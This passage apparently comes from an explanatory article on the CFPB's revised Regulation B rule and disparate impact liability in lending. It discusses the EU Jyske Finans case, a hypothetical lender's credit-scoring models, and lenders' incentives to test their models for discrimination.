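A claim of ethnic discrimination under EU law may also fail if the claimant shows only that a model refuses more people born abroad. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity under a policy for people born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The Court of Justice found no indirect ethnic discrimination, since country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin and the policy did not single out a particular ethnic group. Proving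 a gap for one ethnic group takes data on ethnicity that European lenders seldom hold.

### Room to innovate, or less reason to look

The CFPB argues that fear of claims may stop lenders from trying policies that would expand credit. The trade group America's Credit Unions agrees in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* that the old test could discourage innovative and inclusive programmes. The invented lender shows how this might happen. If its previous scorecard approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the transaction model raised approvals in both groups but lowered the adverse impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.60. A cautious lawyer might have advised against launching it, and 50 people in group B would have missed out on loans. The model would not necessarily have failed the test, but lenders also respond to the cost and uncertainty of defending themselves.

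There is little evidence of how often this happened. The National Fair Housing Alliance says the CFPB identified no policy that lenders had abandoned for this reason. It also cites a letter in which the Innovation Council, whose members include the lender Upstart and the data company Plaid, described disparate impact liability as part of a "pro-innovation framework". Upstart and Plaid are the kind of companies the rule should help most, so their group's support for the old test counts against the bureau's argument. The bureau says only that the test may burden developers of AI models and could make it harder to use those models to expand credit.

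However, the complaint's claim that removing unjustified barriers benefits everyone is too broad. It relies on one borrower's approval not requiring another's refusal, which is true if a lender can fund everyone who meets its standard. The hypothetical lender makes a fixed number of loans, so under the fairer model it refuses 120 people in group A whom it accepts under the current model.

BLDS and SolasAI say in the National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint that they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair lending services. This is more direct evidence that lenders have less reason to look for disparities, although the two firms have an obvious interest in saying so and give no figures. Their account does fit lenders' incentives. Under the old legal test, a lender could be liable for a gap it didn't know about, so it had reason to find the gap before a regulator did.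 If only intent matters, a lender that tests and finds a proxy may create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing.

The complaint also cites letters from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce about the fear that fixing a gap could count as disparate treatment. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Its refusal leaves lenders less certain about voluntary testing, even though the bureau presents the rule as clarifying.

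Some lenders will keep testing for unintended disparities, because mortgage lenders and companies in states such as Massachusetts can still face claims over them. One commenter told the bureau that, for this reason, banks' compliance programmes would hardly change. Practices are likely to change more at lenders that offer only cards or personal loans in states that don't allow such claims. A national lender may prefer to build one model that satisfies the strictest state, but it could instead test only the versions it uses where the law requires testing.
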